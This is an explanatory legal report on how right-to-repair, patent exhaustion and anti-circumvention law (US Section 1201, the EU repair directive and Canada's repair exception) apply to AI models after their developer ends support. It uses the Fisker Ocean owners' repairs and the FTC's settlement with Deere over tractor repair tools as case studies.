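# Repairing and modifying AI models after the developer ends support: what right-to-repair and anti-circumvention law imply

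## What repair law and anti-circumvention law cover, and how people hold AI models

Right to repair is the common name for laws and legal doctrines that let owners, or repairers they choose, fix a product without the maker's permission, or that require the maker to supply parts, tools and information. The campaign began with independent car mechanics who wanted access to manufacturers' diagnostic systems, and it has since spread to phones, tractors and powered wheelchairs. Anti-circumvention law can hinder repair because it forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban covers locks on the software in almost any machine with a chip. Developers now abandon AI models too, but legislators drafted neither body of law with AI models in mind.

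In the United States, the owner of an electric car whose maker has gone bankrupt may replace any worn part. If the car has a software fault and the software is locked behind a password that only the maker's dealers had, she may for now bypass the password to diagnose and repair the car, but she will struggle to find anyone who can lawfully sell her a tool for the job. If someone wants to keep using an AI model after its developer ends support, what he may do depends on whether the model's files are on the developer's computers, inside a device he has at home, or on his own disk.

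### Three meanings of "right to repair"

"Right to repair" can mean a freedom to fix what one owns, a duty on the maker to help with repairs, or permission to break a digital lock. A person can have any one of these without the others, but the car's owner needs all three.

American courts developed the freedom to repair mostly in patent cases. In *Aro Manufacturing Co. v. Convertible Top Replacement Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a convertible roof whose patent covered the combination of fabric, supporting frame and sealing mechanism. The fabric wore out after about three years, while the other parts normally lasted as long as the car, and Aro sold replacement fabric cut to fit. The patent's owner argued that the fabric was expensive, fairly durable and the heart of the invention, so anyone who replaced it was rebuilding the patented roof. The Court rejected each of these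 as a test. It held that an owner who replaces worn, unpatented parts is repairing her property, even if she replaces the same part repeatedly or different parts in turn. Forbidden "reconstruction" occurs only when someone in fact makes a new article after the old one, as a whole, is spent. The Court's example was a firm that bought severed metal straps from cotton bales as scrap, rejoined them and sold them for baling again.

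Aro had only supplied the fabric, and it was not liable because its customers had not infringed the patent. In patent law, a supplier cannot contribute to an infringement that did not happen. Under anti-circumvention law, a supplier's liability does not depend on whether the user broke the law, and this difference matters a great deal for abandoned products.

A related doctrine, exhaustion, ends a patent owner's control over an item once the owner sells it. *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017) arose because other firms refilled Lexmark's used toner cartridges. The Supreme Court held that a sale uses up all the seller's patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions the seller tries to attach and wherever the sale takes place (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales*, 2017). The Association of Research Libraries (2017) highlighted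 the Court's example of a shop that restores used cars, which can do business only because it is free to repair and resell any car whose owner brings it in. However, Ropes & Gray point out that the seller may still try to enforce a contract against the buyer. Exhaustion also requires a sale, so a company that rents out access to its product, or licenses a copy of it, can argue that it never sold anything.

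None of this requires a maker to help with repairs. That duty comes from statutes, which in the United States are state laws. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey from July, reports that 13 states have repair laws and that there is no general federal one. Nine of the 13 cover consumer electronics, Maine and Massachusetts cover only vehicles, and Maryland and Nevada cover only wheelchairs and other mobility devices. Colorado covers farm equipment as well as electronics and wheelchairs. The laws usually require makers to provide parts, tools and documentation "on fair and reasonable terms", but the details vary. California requires makers to keep supplying materials for products priced above $100 for seven years after the last date of manufacture. Kansas and Texas let a maker provide a refund or a replacement instead. Oregon and Washington forbid parts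 pairing, the use of software locks that make a device reject a replacement part. Maryland's wheelchair law is unusually demanding about software. It requires makers to provide the software tools free of charge, and the tools must work without an internet connection or the maker's authorisation.

These laws would probably help the user of an abandoned AI model only if the model was sold as part of a physical device. Minnesota's law applies to a "hardware product" that depends on digital electronics, and Texas and Kansas use similar definitions. Kansas's law also protects trade secrets and source code, and a developer would surely claim a model's weights as trade secrets. A more basic problem, which the car's owner also faces, is that a duty to supply parts is worth little when the company that owes it has closed.

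The statutes have also had very little enforcement. Most of the newer ones leave it to the state attorney general. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under 'Right To Repair' Law* (2026) reported in September that no state on its list had enforced its law. The list has only eight states, but some of those it omits had little or no time to act, since Connecticut's law began to apply in July 2026 and Kansas's takes effect in July 2027. Colorado's statutes name no enforcer and instead leave owners and repairers to sue. In 2026 Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with repair technicians, brought separate suits against Toast, which supplies restaurant payment terminals, Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras, and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital cameras. In the Toast case it alleges that it has had hundreds of requests to fix failed batteries, touchscreens and card readers,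 and that it could not complete some repairs because Toast failed or refused to supply the materials. The suits will test whether the duty can be enforced in practice, but they will not settle much about makers that have disappeared, because all three defendants are still in business.

The European Union puts a heavier duty on manufacturers by requiring them to carry out repairs themselves. According to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*, Directive 2024/1799 has applied since 31 July 2026. Manufacturers of listed products, such as fridges and smartphones, must repair them within a reasonable time and for a reasonable price, even after the seller's legal guarantee has run out. Under the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), a manufacturer can refuse only if repair is factually or legally impossible, not because it would be expensive or because someone else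 has repaired the product before. If the manufacturer is based outside the Union, the duty falls on its representative there. If it has no representative, the duty falls on the importer, and if there is no importer, on the distributor.

The directive also forbids makers to impede repair through contract terms, hardware or software unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, which include protecting intellectual property. That exception could permit much of what the rule forbids, because a maker can describe nearly any software lock as copyright protection. The duty to repair applies only to physical goods for which the EU already has repairability rules, so it does not cover an AI model on its own.

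Compliance with the older product rules has been discouraging. Opsomer (2026), in *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules*, examined 2,334 smartphone records in the EU's public product register and found that only about 18% listed a website where readers could easily find repair instructions or spare-part prices. In about half of the records, the website field was blank. Opsomer speaks for the repair company iFixit and wrote for a campaign group, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can check the number of blank fields in the register.

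### Section 1201: the lock, the tool and the three-year exemption

The third meaning is permission to break digital locks, which people need only because Congress restricted breaking them. The restriction is in Section 1201 of US copyright law, passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), it was meant to encourage copyright owners to release their works in digital form by protecting those works against unauthorised access. Section 1201 covers two kinds of lock. An access control keeps people from getting at a work, as a password on a streaming service does. A copy control prevents copying or some other use that copyright reserves to the owner. The lock on a DVD does both.

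The ban on the act of circumvention applies only to access controls. Under the statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* reproduces, to circumvent means to decrypt a work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the lock, without the copyright owner's authority. Even a weak lock qualifies if, in ordinary operation, a person needs to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A simple password on a car's control software fits that description. On a literal reading, the ban applies even if the person who guesses the password owns the car and copies nothing.

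At least one court has read the ban less literally. Communications of the ACM's *An Emergent Legal Right to Repair Electronic Devices* describes a case from the 2000s in which StorageTek, a maker of tape-storage systems, sued an independent firm that had bypassed a password to read the system's error messages. The appeals court found no violation because the firm had bypassed the password only to do maintenance and had not created a risk of software piracy. The vote was two to one, though, and the article cautions repairers against relying too heavily on a single split decision.

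Besides banning the act of circumvention, the law has two bans on tools, usually called the trafficking bans. One covers tools for defeating access controls, and the other covers tools for defeating copy controls. Nobody may make, import, offer to the public or provide a technology, product or service that is designed primarily for circumvention, has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention, or is marketed by its supplier for circumvention. The word "service" can describe a repair shop as well as a website that offers a download. A court may award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device or service. Wilful violation for commercial gain is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

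The statute's permanent exceptions are narrow. They cover libraries, law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and the protection of personal data, among other purposes, but none is for repair as such. The exception for reverse engineering comes closest to helping the owner of an abandoned product. It lets someone who has lawfully obtained the right to use a program bypass its lock for the sole purpose of working out how to make an independently created program exchange information with it. That person may also build the tools needed for this and share them for the same purpose, which most of the exceptions don't allow. A programmer who writes a substitute server for a defunct company's gadget therefore has a respectable argument that the exception applies, because the server is an independent program that must exchange information with the gadget's software. The exception doesn't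 cover an owner who only wants to fix a bug in that software.

Everyone else depends on exemptions that last three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes the process, which begins with petitions from the public. Petitioners have to show that the ban hampers lawful uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to in the next three years. Supporters and opponents then file evidence in three rounds, the Office holds hearings and consults the Commerce Department, and the Librarian of Congress adopts the final list of exemptions. The process takes a little over a year.

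An exemption lapses unless somebody asks to renew it. Renewal is fairly easy. The petitioner submits one or two paragraphs of explanation and a signed declaration that nothing material has changed, which is enough unless an opponent produces evidence of new legal or factual developments. Renewal keeps the old wording, so anyone who wants a wider exemption must file a new petition and build a new record. The present list dates from October 2024, and the proceeding to replace it is already open. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*.

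The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* currently lists 22 classes, from motion pictures to 3D printers. The vehicle class allows the car's owner to bypass her password. The class for consumer devices covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair. It defines repair as restoring the device to working order "in accordance with its original specifications", including any authorised changes to those specifications. This definition does not cover improvements. Communications of the ACM reports that in the 2021 round, the Office rejected a request for permission to modify software-enabled devices generally.

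One exempted class deals directly with abandonment, and it covers video games. Some games will not start until they have checked in with the publisher's server. Once the publisher has announced the end of server support and ended it, or the server has been off for six months, the owner of a lawfully acquired game may bypass the check and modify the program to play at home. The exemption covers such private play only if the game works without any copyrightable content that was stored on the server, so it does not help players whose games were largely hosted there.

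An exemption lifts only the ban on the act of circumvention. The Copyright Office cannot lift the bans on trafficking in circumvention tools; only Congress can. In *Aro*, the supplier was not liable because the car owners were not, but under section 1201 a supplier can be liable for selling an owner a tool that she may legally use. An exemption therefore fully benefits only the minority of owners who can write their own software.

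The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Copyright Act (diagnosis, maintenance and repair)* (2024) lets people circumvent a lock for the sole purpose of diagnosing, maintaining or repairing a product, provided the locked work forms part of the product. The exception also covers people who do this for someone else, but anyone who infringes copyright in the process loses its protection. It is permanent, so no one has to petition to renew it every three years, and it is not limited to a list of eligible products. According to Mondaq's *Unlocked circumvention of technological protection measures through repair exception*, a companion act for interoperability received assent on the same day.

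The problem of tools remained after the reform. Lavery's *Bill C-244*, a law firm's commentary, calls the change "somewhat timid" because the bans on circumvention devices and circumvention services both remain. An earlier bill would have allowed the devices. Parliament narrowed the later one to comply with Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, which requires all these bans and makes no exception for repair. It is not obvious how the remaining ban on services fits with the express permission to act for another person. Lavery also asks whether replacing a connected device's software counts as maintenance if a new security standard has made the device obsolete. The act does not resolve this question, which bears directly on AI.

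### What an AI model is, and who has it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer produces the weights through training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on a huge body of examples. Fine-tuning continues this training on new and usually much smaller data, and it can give an existing model a new style, subject or skill. Changing a single weight can rarely correct a wrong fact, so people mostly change a model by training it further or by changing the software around it.

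Some of that surrounding software consists of safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can also build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. After support ends, a copy of the weights still includes any trained refusals, but a separate program that filters requests and answers works only as long as somebody runs it.

Support also means something different for a model than for a car. A model's weights don't wear out the way brake pads do, so the same file will behave the same way in ten years if there is still a computer and software that can run it. Support for a model mostly consists of running the servers, fixing security holes in the software around the model, correcting faults that users discover, and releasing versions with newer knowledge. A model has no information about events after its training data end unless someone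 trains it further or connects it to a source such as a search engine. How much of this users lose when support ends depends on how they hold the model.

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and is reached through an app or a programming interface. They never possess the weights, so they cannot modify them directly. When the provider switches the model off, users lose the model, its servers, and any further fixes or updates at once, and keep only the conversations, instructions and documents they saved. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the altered weights generally stay on the provider's machines and disappear along with the original. Repair law offers these users very little. They bought no item in which patent or copyright could be exhausted, and they possess no lock that an exemption would let them open. Their position is like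 that of a player whose game was stored on the company's server, and trying to reach the weights would mean breaking into someone else's computer.

A model can also come built into a device, such as a toy, a speaker or something worn on a lapel. Some of these devices store the weights on a chip inside, while others that look identical from the outside record speech, send it to a hosted model and play back the reply. If the company closes, the first kind keeps talking, though its security holes stay open and its companion phone app may stop working on newer phones. The second kind can still record and play sound, but it no longer gets replies. Its owner still has the whole device, and in principle she can install different software on it or connect it to another server running another model, provided she can get past whatever lock the maker put on it. Section 1201 matters more for models held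 this way than for any others, because the user owns a device she bought and that device very often has an access control.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, usually under a licence. Users who have downloaded one have the most freedom and lose the least when support ends. Their copies keep working, and the developer cannot recall them. They do lose the prospect of corrected versions, security fixes and newer knowledge, and the software that runs the model may gradually become incompatible with new operating systems and chips until somebody patches it. They are technically able to change everything, including the weights and any safeguards in them. Ordinarily no technical lock prevents this, so the limits come from the licence and the general law on what they do with the result. In the European Union, that law can impose a developer's duties on someone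 who modifies a model heavily enough.

However, little of what he is likely to do counts as repair under the Copyright Office's definition. A downloaded model with unchanged weights still works to its original specification, even if its knowledge is out of date. If he trains it on this year's tax rules, he is modifying it. That distinction doesn't matter to him as long as he has no lock to break. But someone who wants to put a newer model in a locked speaker does have a lock to break, and the exemption for consumer devices may not cover her if she is improving the speaker rather than restoring it.

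## Fisker Ocean: owners repairing cars after the maker's bankruptcy

Fisker Inc., a Californian electric-car company, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. The only model it sold was the Ocean, an SUV priced between $40,000 and $70,000. Buyers lost the warranty, the connected services and the over-the-air software updates. There were probably about 8,000 private owners, since one recall covered 11,308 Oceans in the United States, Canada and Europe, according to Fox Business' *Fisker recalling 7,500 SUVs in US, citing issue with water pump*, and Fisker still had more than 3,000 unsold. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* gives a figure of roughly 11,000 owners, but that is the number of cars.

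It is unclear how much the cars depended on Fisker's servers. Electrek reports that almost every system in the Ocean, including the brakes, airbags, gear selection and door locks, had to connect to them periodically, either for diagnostics or for regular operation. Brakes that need a server only for diagnostics would still work without one. When private owners later lost their connection, Electrek listed the losses as remote connectivity, cloud features and a pending software recall, not the ability to drive. The Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026) reports that thousands of people drive the cars daily. The association has an interest in the Ocean's reputation, but it is frank about the faults and admits that some cars are beyond rescue.

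Owners formed the association, a nonprofit, within months of the bankruptcy. It grew to about 4,000 members, perhaps half of all private owners.

### Who got the software

American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to Uber drivers, bought the unsold cars. The Fisker Owners Association conditionally supported the proposed sale of 3,231 Oceans. It expected a large fleet to create a market for spare parts, and Fisker and American Lease had promised to keep talking with it in good faith about software.

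The sale went through in October 2024. Electrek reports that American Lease spent an extra $2.5 million on access to Fisker's source code and cloud services, and agreed to extend connected services to private owners through the association. The agreement was never signed, and it collapsed when American Lease asked the association to pay 58% of the operating costs, which included mobile data, Microsoft's cloud service and software tools. The association asked for itemised invoices, which American Lease refused to provide. Private owners then lost their remote connection.

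The association was probably in its strongest position before the sale was complete, when it had reserved the right to object in court. Afterward, it had only an informal agreement. Electrek concludes that the law should require software escrow, in which a maker deposits its code with a third party for release if the company fails. Escrow would have helped the volunteers who were trying to work out how the car's software behaved, but it would not have settled this dispute over who paid the monthly server bills.

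### Parts, keys, apps and diagnostics

Parts were the easiest problem because Fisker had not built the car. Magna Steyr, an Austrian contract manufacturer that also builds cars for BMW and Mercedes-Benz, built it and is still in business. So is Chevalier, which supplies the door handles and the controller that lets a phone act as a key. Tsunami Automotive now sells parts in the United States, Tidal Wave sells them in the European Union, and other sellers offer salvaged ones. In Europe, skilled members of the association travel to other owners to make repairs. Owners rarely need anyone's permission to fit a part, an ordinary freedom that the Supreme Court protected in *Aro*.

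The obstacles here are physical. The association calls the supply of parts "genuinely good", but windshields are still scarce, and insurers have written off cars after minor accidents because parts and specialised labour are hard to find. Some insurers refuse to cover the Ocean at all. Even replacing the original 12-volt battery requires calibrating a sensor afterwards.

A replacement key fob cost roughly $1,000 until the association organised group purchases, which cut the price to a fraction of that. Fobs must be paired with the car to work, so the association also held free pairing events, which saved each owner between $100 and $250. It now provides an update for the phone-key controller that makes the fobs more reliable and lets owners use a replacement app. The supplier's survival may matter legally as well as practically, because if Chevalier owns the controller's software and approved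 the update, the update involved no circumvention and needed no exemption.

The developer MichaelOE made the first replacement for Fisker's phone app. He worked out how the app communicated with Fisker's servers and wrote a program that provides the same information and buttons in Home Assistant, a popular home-automation system. He published the code for anyone to use. The program still reads its values from the cloud service, so it can replace the app but not the servers. OceanLink Pulse, a device that owners plug into the car, supplies new hardware for navigation, streaming and remote commands, and adds Apple CarPlay and Android Auto.

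Diagnosing faults took more investigation. The computers in a car exchange messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus, and the Ocean has several of these networks. Volunteers recorded the messages and published files for translating them into readable values. One volunteer, Majd Srour, wrote a series of articles on decoding the car's fault codes, aiming to let owners run their own scans from a phone instead of a dealer's tool.

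Reading a fault code is much easier than correcting the software that caused it. The association hired independent experts to reverse-engineer Fisker's software patches, and members taught one another to install firmware, the software stored in the car's individual computers. But Magna and other suppliers had written the core driving software, and owners on the forums disagreed about whether anyone could ever get into it. Volunteers concentrated on the entertainment system, connectivity and diagnostics. Carmakers also commonly sign their software with a secret cryptographic key. Owners don't need the key to read the car's internal messages, but a computer that checks for the signature will reject any program they write without it.

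### Who carried out the recalls

The volunteers could not fix a fault in the brake software themselves. In August 2024, two months into its bankruptcy, Fisker reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of car safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-623* (2024). When a driver braked over a bump, braking from the electric motor cut out and took 740 milliseconds to recover, so the car felt as if it were speeding up, though the friction brakes kept working. Fisker planned to send all 7,745 American cars new brake software from Bosch in an over-the-air update. It told the regulator that only Fisker and the software's supplier could provide this remedy.

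Recalled Oceans did get repaired after Fisker's bankruptcy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026) lists 1,703 repaired cars for the third quarter of 2024, 7,549 for the first quarter of 2025 and all 7,745 by the end of that year. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) shows that a separate recall for loss of drive power reached all 6,864 cars by the third quarter of 2025.

These figures look a little too good, because neither report lists a single car as unreachable or removed from the count, although insurers had been writing Oceans off. Both reports also give the same number of repaired cars for the end of 2024, 3,503. One update may have contained both fixes, or someone may have copied a number. The filings are still in Fisker's name and do not identify who did the work. American Lease had the code and the cloud service, so the updates probably went through its systems.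 If the recall that Electrek describes as blocked was one of these two, it later went ahead.

Under federal law, a carmaker's recall duties survive a Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing. The association pressed to include the recalls in the bankruptcy proceedings, and Carscoops reported that under the approved plan owners would not have to pay for recall repairs. In November 2024 Fisker issued another recall because an Ocean could shift into neutral if the driver selected park while the car was still rolling.

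The recalls that required new hardware had lower completion rates. The listing *Water pump failure can cause loss of drive power* gives a rate of about 60% for 7,545 cars, and *Door handles can stick and fail to open* gives much the same rate for 8,204. These rates are undated and may be older than the software figures, but the difference makes sense. Owners could buy and fit a pump themselves, but every car needed a new pump and someone to fit it. The brake software had to come from someone with the code and the servers, but once sent out, it could reach the whole fleet.

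### What the vehicle exemption permits

Much of what the volunteers did to the software would be risky in the United States without an exemption from section 1201's ban on circumvention. The current exemption (Federal Register, 2024) covers programs that control how a lawfully acquired vehicle functions, so people who buy a used Ocean can rely on it on the same terms as first owners. Circumvention must be "a necessary step to allow the diagnosis, repair, or lawful modification" of a vehicle function, and its purpose must not be to gain unauthorised access to other copyrighted works.

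The vehicle exemption covers "lawful modification," so it is much wider than the one for consumer devices, which does not cover improvements. Fisker promised hands-free driving for the Ocean but closed before delivering it. Tsui (2026) reports in *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* that Comma AI, whose driving system is compatible with more than 325 cars, is now bringing hands-free driving to the Ocean. Because the car never had this feature, adding it is an improvement rather than a repair. If an owner had to bypass a lock to add such a feature, the vehicle exemption could still apply, provided the result complied with safety law.

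The exemption excludes programs "accessed through a separate subscription service". It also covers only software inside the vehicle, so it doesn't give anyone the right to access the servers that American Lease took over.

The first version of the exemption, from 2015, would have helped Ocean owners much less. It required owners to bypass the locks themselves, and it excluded programs designed mainly for entertainment and telematics (the exchange of data between a car and outside systems), where the Fisker volunteers did much of their work. The 2018 rule dropped both restrictions but added the exclusion for subscription services. The text no longer specifies who must do the work, so a mechanic or a more skilled neighbour may do it. The 2021 rule extended the exemption to boats. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress added a second exemption, for vehicle data. It lets owners and lessees, "or those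 acting on their behalf", bypass locks to read, store and share operational data, including diagnostics.

Carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency opposed the original exemption. The carmakers argued that amateurs who altered vehicle software could make cars dangerous or defeat their emission controls. The Copyright Office recommended the exemption anyway, but with a 12-month delay so that the safety and environmental regulators could prepare. Early versions also excluded anyone whose circumvention broke another law. The present text instead states that the exemption is no defence to liability under other laws, including the rules of the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency. A regulator can therefore still penalise a repair that breaches a safety rule, but the breach no longer automatically creates a copyright violation too. The exemption still covers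 only lawful modifications.

When the Office renewed the exemption for medical devices in 2024, it answered this kind of objection in general terms, saying that "the focus of this proceeding is on copyright-related considerations." That does not resolve the carmakers' worry, because the exemption does not require competence, and someone who misunderstands brake software can kill people. But copyright is a poor way to prevent this, since a lock protects faulty code as well as sound code, and the Ocean's brake fault was in software that Fisker had approved.

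Opposition to the vehicle repair exemption has since faded, and nobody filed against its renewal in 2024, when the repair company iFixit and MEMA, a trade association of vehicle suppliers, petitioned for it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists both vehicle exemptions among those now up for renewal. On 28 October 2026 the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Librarian has yet to adopt the recommendation, but car owners can reasonably expect to keep their permission until October 2030.

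### Using a tool and publishing it

Like every exemption, this one leaves the trafficking ban in place. Suppose a volunteer writes a program that bypasses a password on the Ocean's control software and clears a fault. The exemption lets her run it on her own car. If she runs it on a neighbour's car, the exemption still covers the bypass itself, because the text no longer limits who performs it. But if she advertises the same help to strangers, she may be offering a circumvention "service", which the trafficking ban forbids. If she uploads the program to GitHub, she is offering the public a technology designed to defeat an access control, and the exemption cannot protect her even if everyone who downloads it uses it lawfully.

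Many of the published Fisker projects may be legally safe because they don't bypass a lock. For example, a file that translates a car's fault codes doesn't bypass one if the car sends those codes unencrypted over its internal wiring. MichaelOE's program could also fall under the statute's permanent exception for making independent programs work together, which allows people to share tools. A published program for replacing locked brake software would have neither defence. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the tools that owners would find hardest to make themselves.

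The maker's bankruptcy does not remove that risk. Anyone injured by a violation of section 1201 may sue, and copyright in a car's software lasts after the company that sold the car is gone. Fisker's code passed to American Lease, and suppliers such as Bosch may hold rights in the code they wrote. Electrek describes the volunteers' work as open and mentions no lawsuit against them. Perhaps rights holders have little to gain by suing volunteers who keep the cars running, but they could still sue.

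### The conditions that made repair workable

The owners had the whole car, and it could still drive without a server. Without the cloud, they lost convenience and updates. If the Ocean had needed a response from Fisker's servers each time someone pressed the accelerator, the right to bypass a password in the car would have been of very little use.

Fisker's extensive outsourcing also helped. Other companies knew how to make the parts, wanted to keep selling them and sometimes had the authority to update their software. Owners have no other company to turn to when a single company designs, builds and programs the whole product.

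Thousands of people owned nearly identical cars, each valuable enough to be worth some effort to repair. The association can charge $400 a year for membership because that is far less than the price of another car. Owners of a cheap gadget might have the same legal rights but never raise the money to use them. Car owners also had unusually broad legal permission to improve their cars and to have other people do the work.

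None of this was enough to fix the brake software. That repair required the source code or the supplier who wrote it, a working way to deliver the update, and a recall duty that survived the bankruptcy.

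## Deere tractors and emission controls: where repair ends and tampering begins

Unlike Fisker, Deere & Company, the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States, shows no sign of disappearing. But for years it let only its own dealers use the software that many repairs require. One of its reasons was that owners with full access might disable the emission controls. US law forbids disabling them, and its rules on when an owner may switch off a protection are a useful starting point for thinking about the safeguards in an AI model.

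### The software that only dealers had

A large tractor or combine harvester can contain more than 20 small computers, each of which monitors or controls particular functions. If one fails, a farmer can fit a new one, but it won't be fully repaired until someone downloads the right code from a Deere server and installs it. Some replacement sensors and valves also need code installed this way. Deere's program for installing it, Service ADVISOR, was available only to authorised dealers.

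The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere over this arrangement in January 2025, and five states have since joined the suit. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), farmers could buy a weaker version of the program for $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. It provided some diagnostic information but could not install code or open Deere's database of solutions to known faults. Tools from other companies, such as Bosch, could not do these things either.

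Farmers could therefore do all the physical work and still have to pay a dealer $130 to $200 an hour to finish the repair. Often they could not tell in advance whether they would need a dealer. Across 14 families of equipment, the FTC counted 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve, and only 185 of them, about 6%, came with a message to contact one.

The legal claim was monopolisation. Only Deere could make a fully functional repair tool, and by withholding it, Deere ensured that only its dealers could do repairs that needed one. The FTC argued that Deere wanted to sell more parts, because dealers fit Deere parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent mechanics often choose cheaper generic ones. Deere maintained that its practices were lawful, according to Equipment World's *Deere to Settle Right to Repair Class Action Lawsuit for $99M*. It later settled without admitting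 wrongdoing, so no court has ruled on the claim.

A voluntary promise and a state law had already failed to solve the problem. Deere had promised farm groups that it would make parts and tools available, but 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* describes them as often unavailable, inferior or unreasonably expensive, and the promise as having little or no means of enforcement. Colorado passed a repair law for farm equipment in 2023, but the FTC alleged that Deere kept selling the same weaker tool there as everywhere else. In August 2025, seven months after the FTC sued, Deere launched a better tool, PRO Service, which lets owners install code themselves.

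### What the settlement requires and leaves out

The parties filed their settlement on 8 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out the terms. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent repairers the same repair resources it gives its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". These resources let a farmer clear fault codes, install code on replacement parts, reset an electronic lock that blocks a repair, and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also instruct its dealers to sell the tools to anyone who asks and not to retaliate against people who use them.

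The FTC tried to anticipate how Deere might evade the order. One Deere employee had predicted that the weaker tool's price would deter nearly all customers, but that offering it would protect the company from the accusation that it offered nothing. Deere must now consider what farmers and independent repairers can afford when it sets prices, according to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). The order covers new tools once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have them, which leaves room for pilot projects.

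Because Deere supplies the tools and authorises their use, farmers need no exemption from section 1201, and nobody risks breaking the trafficking ban. This puts farmers in a much better position than the Fisker volunteers, but it depends on a manufacturer that still exists and that a court can compel to act.

The order doesn't help a farmer who wants to improve his machine. It defines the necessary tools as those the equipment needs to work "in accordance with factory specifications", and it lets Deere keep its intellectual property. It also gives farmers only the same access as dealers, whose software installs Deere's code without letting them read or change it. A farmer who wants to write different engine software must still rely on the section 1201 exemption for vehicles, which also covers farm machinery, and work out for himself how to bypass the software lock.

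The order also leaves a less obvious gap for engines that an outside manufacturer, identified only as "Company A", supplies for a limited number of Deere models. Deere must use its best efforts to get Company A's approval before it offers owners certain functions for those engines, including clearing fault codes and installing code. Once it has approval, Deere has 90 days to offer them. The order sets no date by which Company A must answer, although Ferguson wrote that farmers would have everything dealers have by the end of 2026.

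The order lasts ten years, but Deere puts the average life of a combine at 17, so a machine bought today will probably outlast the order. Deere must tell the FTC 30 days before it dissolves, but the order does not require it to deposit its code or keep a server running for remaining users. The most useful provision for an abandoned machine may be the requirement that Deere offer offline diagnostics and reprogramming by 31 December 2026. Its usefulness will depend on whether the offline tool can keep working indefinitely without Deere's servers.

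The settlement becomes a binding order only when the judge signs it, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, and the FTC lists the case as pending. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. How many farmers will benefit is hard to know. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired report that compared PRO Service's daily users, about a thousand a year after its launch, with the some 1.8 million Deere machines in the country. That comparison is a little unfair because most machines don't need a repair on any given day, but Wired also found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of the service.

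Farmers' compensation for past repairs comes from a separate class action settlement, which sets up a $99 million fund for people who paid dealers to repair large equipment from January 2018. Court papers that Tsai's sources cite put the recovery at 26% to 53% of the overcharges, compared with a more typical 5% to 15%. The settlement also restricts changes to core software and factory performance settings, according to St. James in *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*.

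### The ban on disabling emission controls

Modern diesel engines usually treat their exhaust, many by injecting a fluid into it, to reduce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. If the system develops a fault or runs out of fluid, the engine's software can cut power until the machine barely moves, which farmers call limp mode. This is meant to make owners fix the system, but a failed sensor can trigger it just as a real pollution problem can. During harvest, a farmer may lose days waiting for someone who can reset the engine.

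The Clean Air Act bans tampering, which means knowingly removing an emission control or making it inoperative. The ban applies to everyone, including people working on their own vehicles. The Act also bans making, selling or installing defeat devices, which are parts and software whose main effect is to bypass emission controls. Section 1201 similarly has separate rules for circumvention and for the tools used to do it. But the Clean Air Act has a permanent exception for repair, which by its wording applies to both bans. It allows people to disable a control to fix something, provided the control works properly afterwards.

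The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated this exception twice in 2026. *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026), a 30 January letter to makers of off-road diesel engines, reaffirmed that people may take an engine out of its approved state to repair it. On 1 July the EPA (2026) likewise told makers of cars and trucks that an owner or mechanic may use tools that temporarily disable an emission control, as long as the vehicle is back in its "certified configuration", the state the agency approved, before it returns to service. Manufacturers don't have to share their software code. Neither letter changed the law, and the July one expressly has no legal force.

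Because a mechanic can't always prove that a repair has left emissions unchanged, the EPA has since 1974 not treated a repair as tampering if the person had a "reasonable basis" for knowing that it would not make emissions worse. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists examples from the current policy, which dates from 2020, such as returning the engine to its original configuration, using a part that has passed emissions tests, and relying on a part maker's statement that the part performs identically. The policy is stricter about the onboard diagnostic system, which reports whether the emission controls are working. The EPA may act against someone who interferes with that system even if emissions don't rise.

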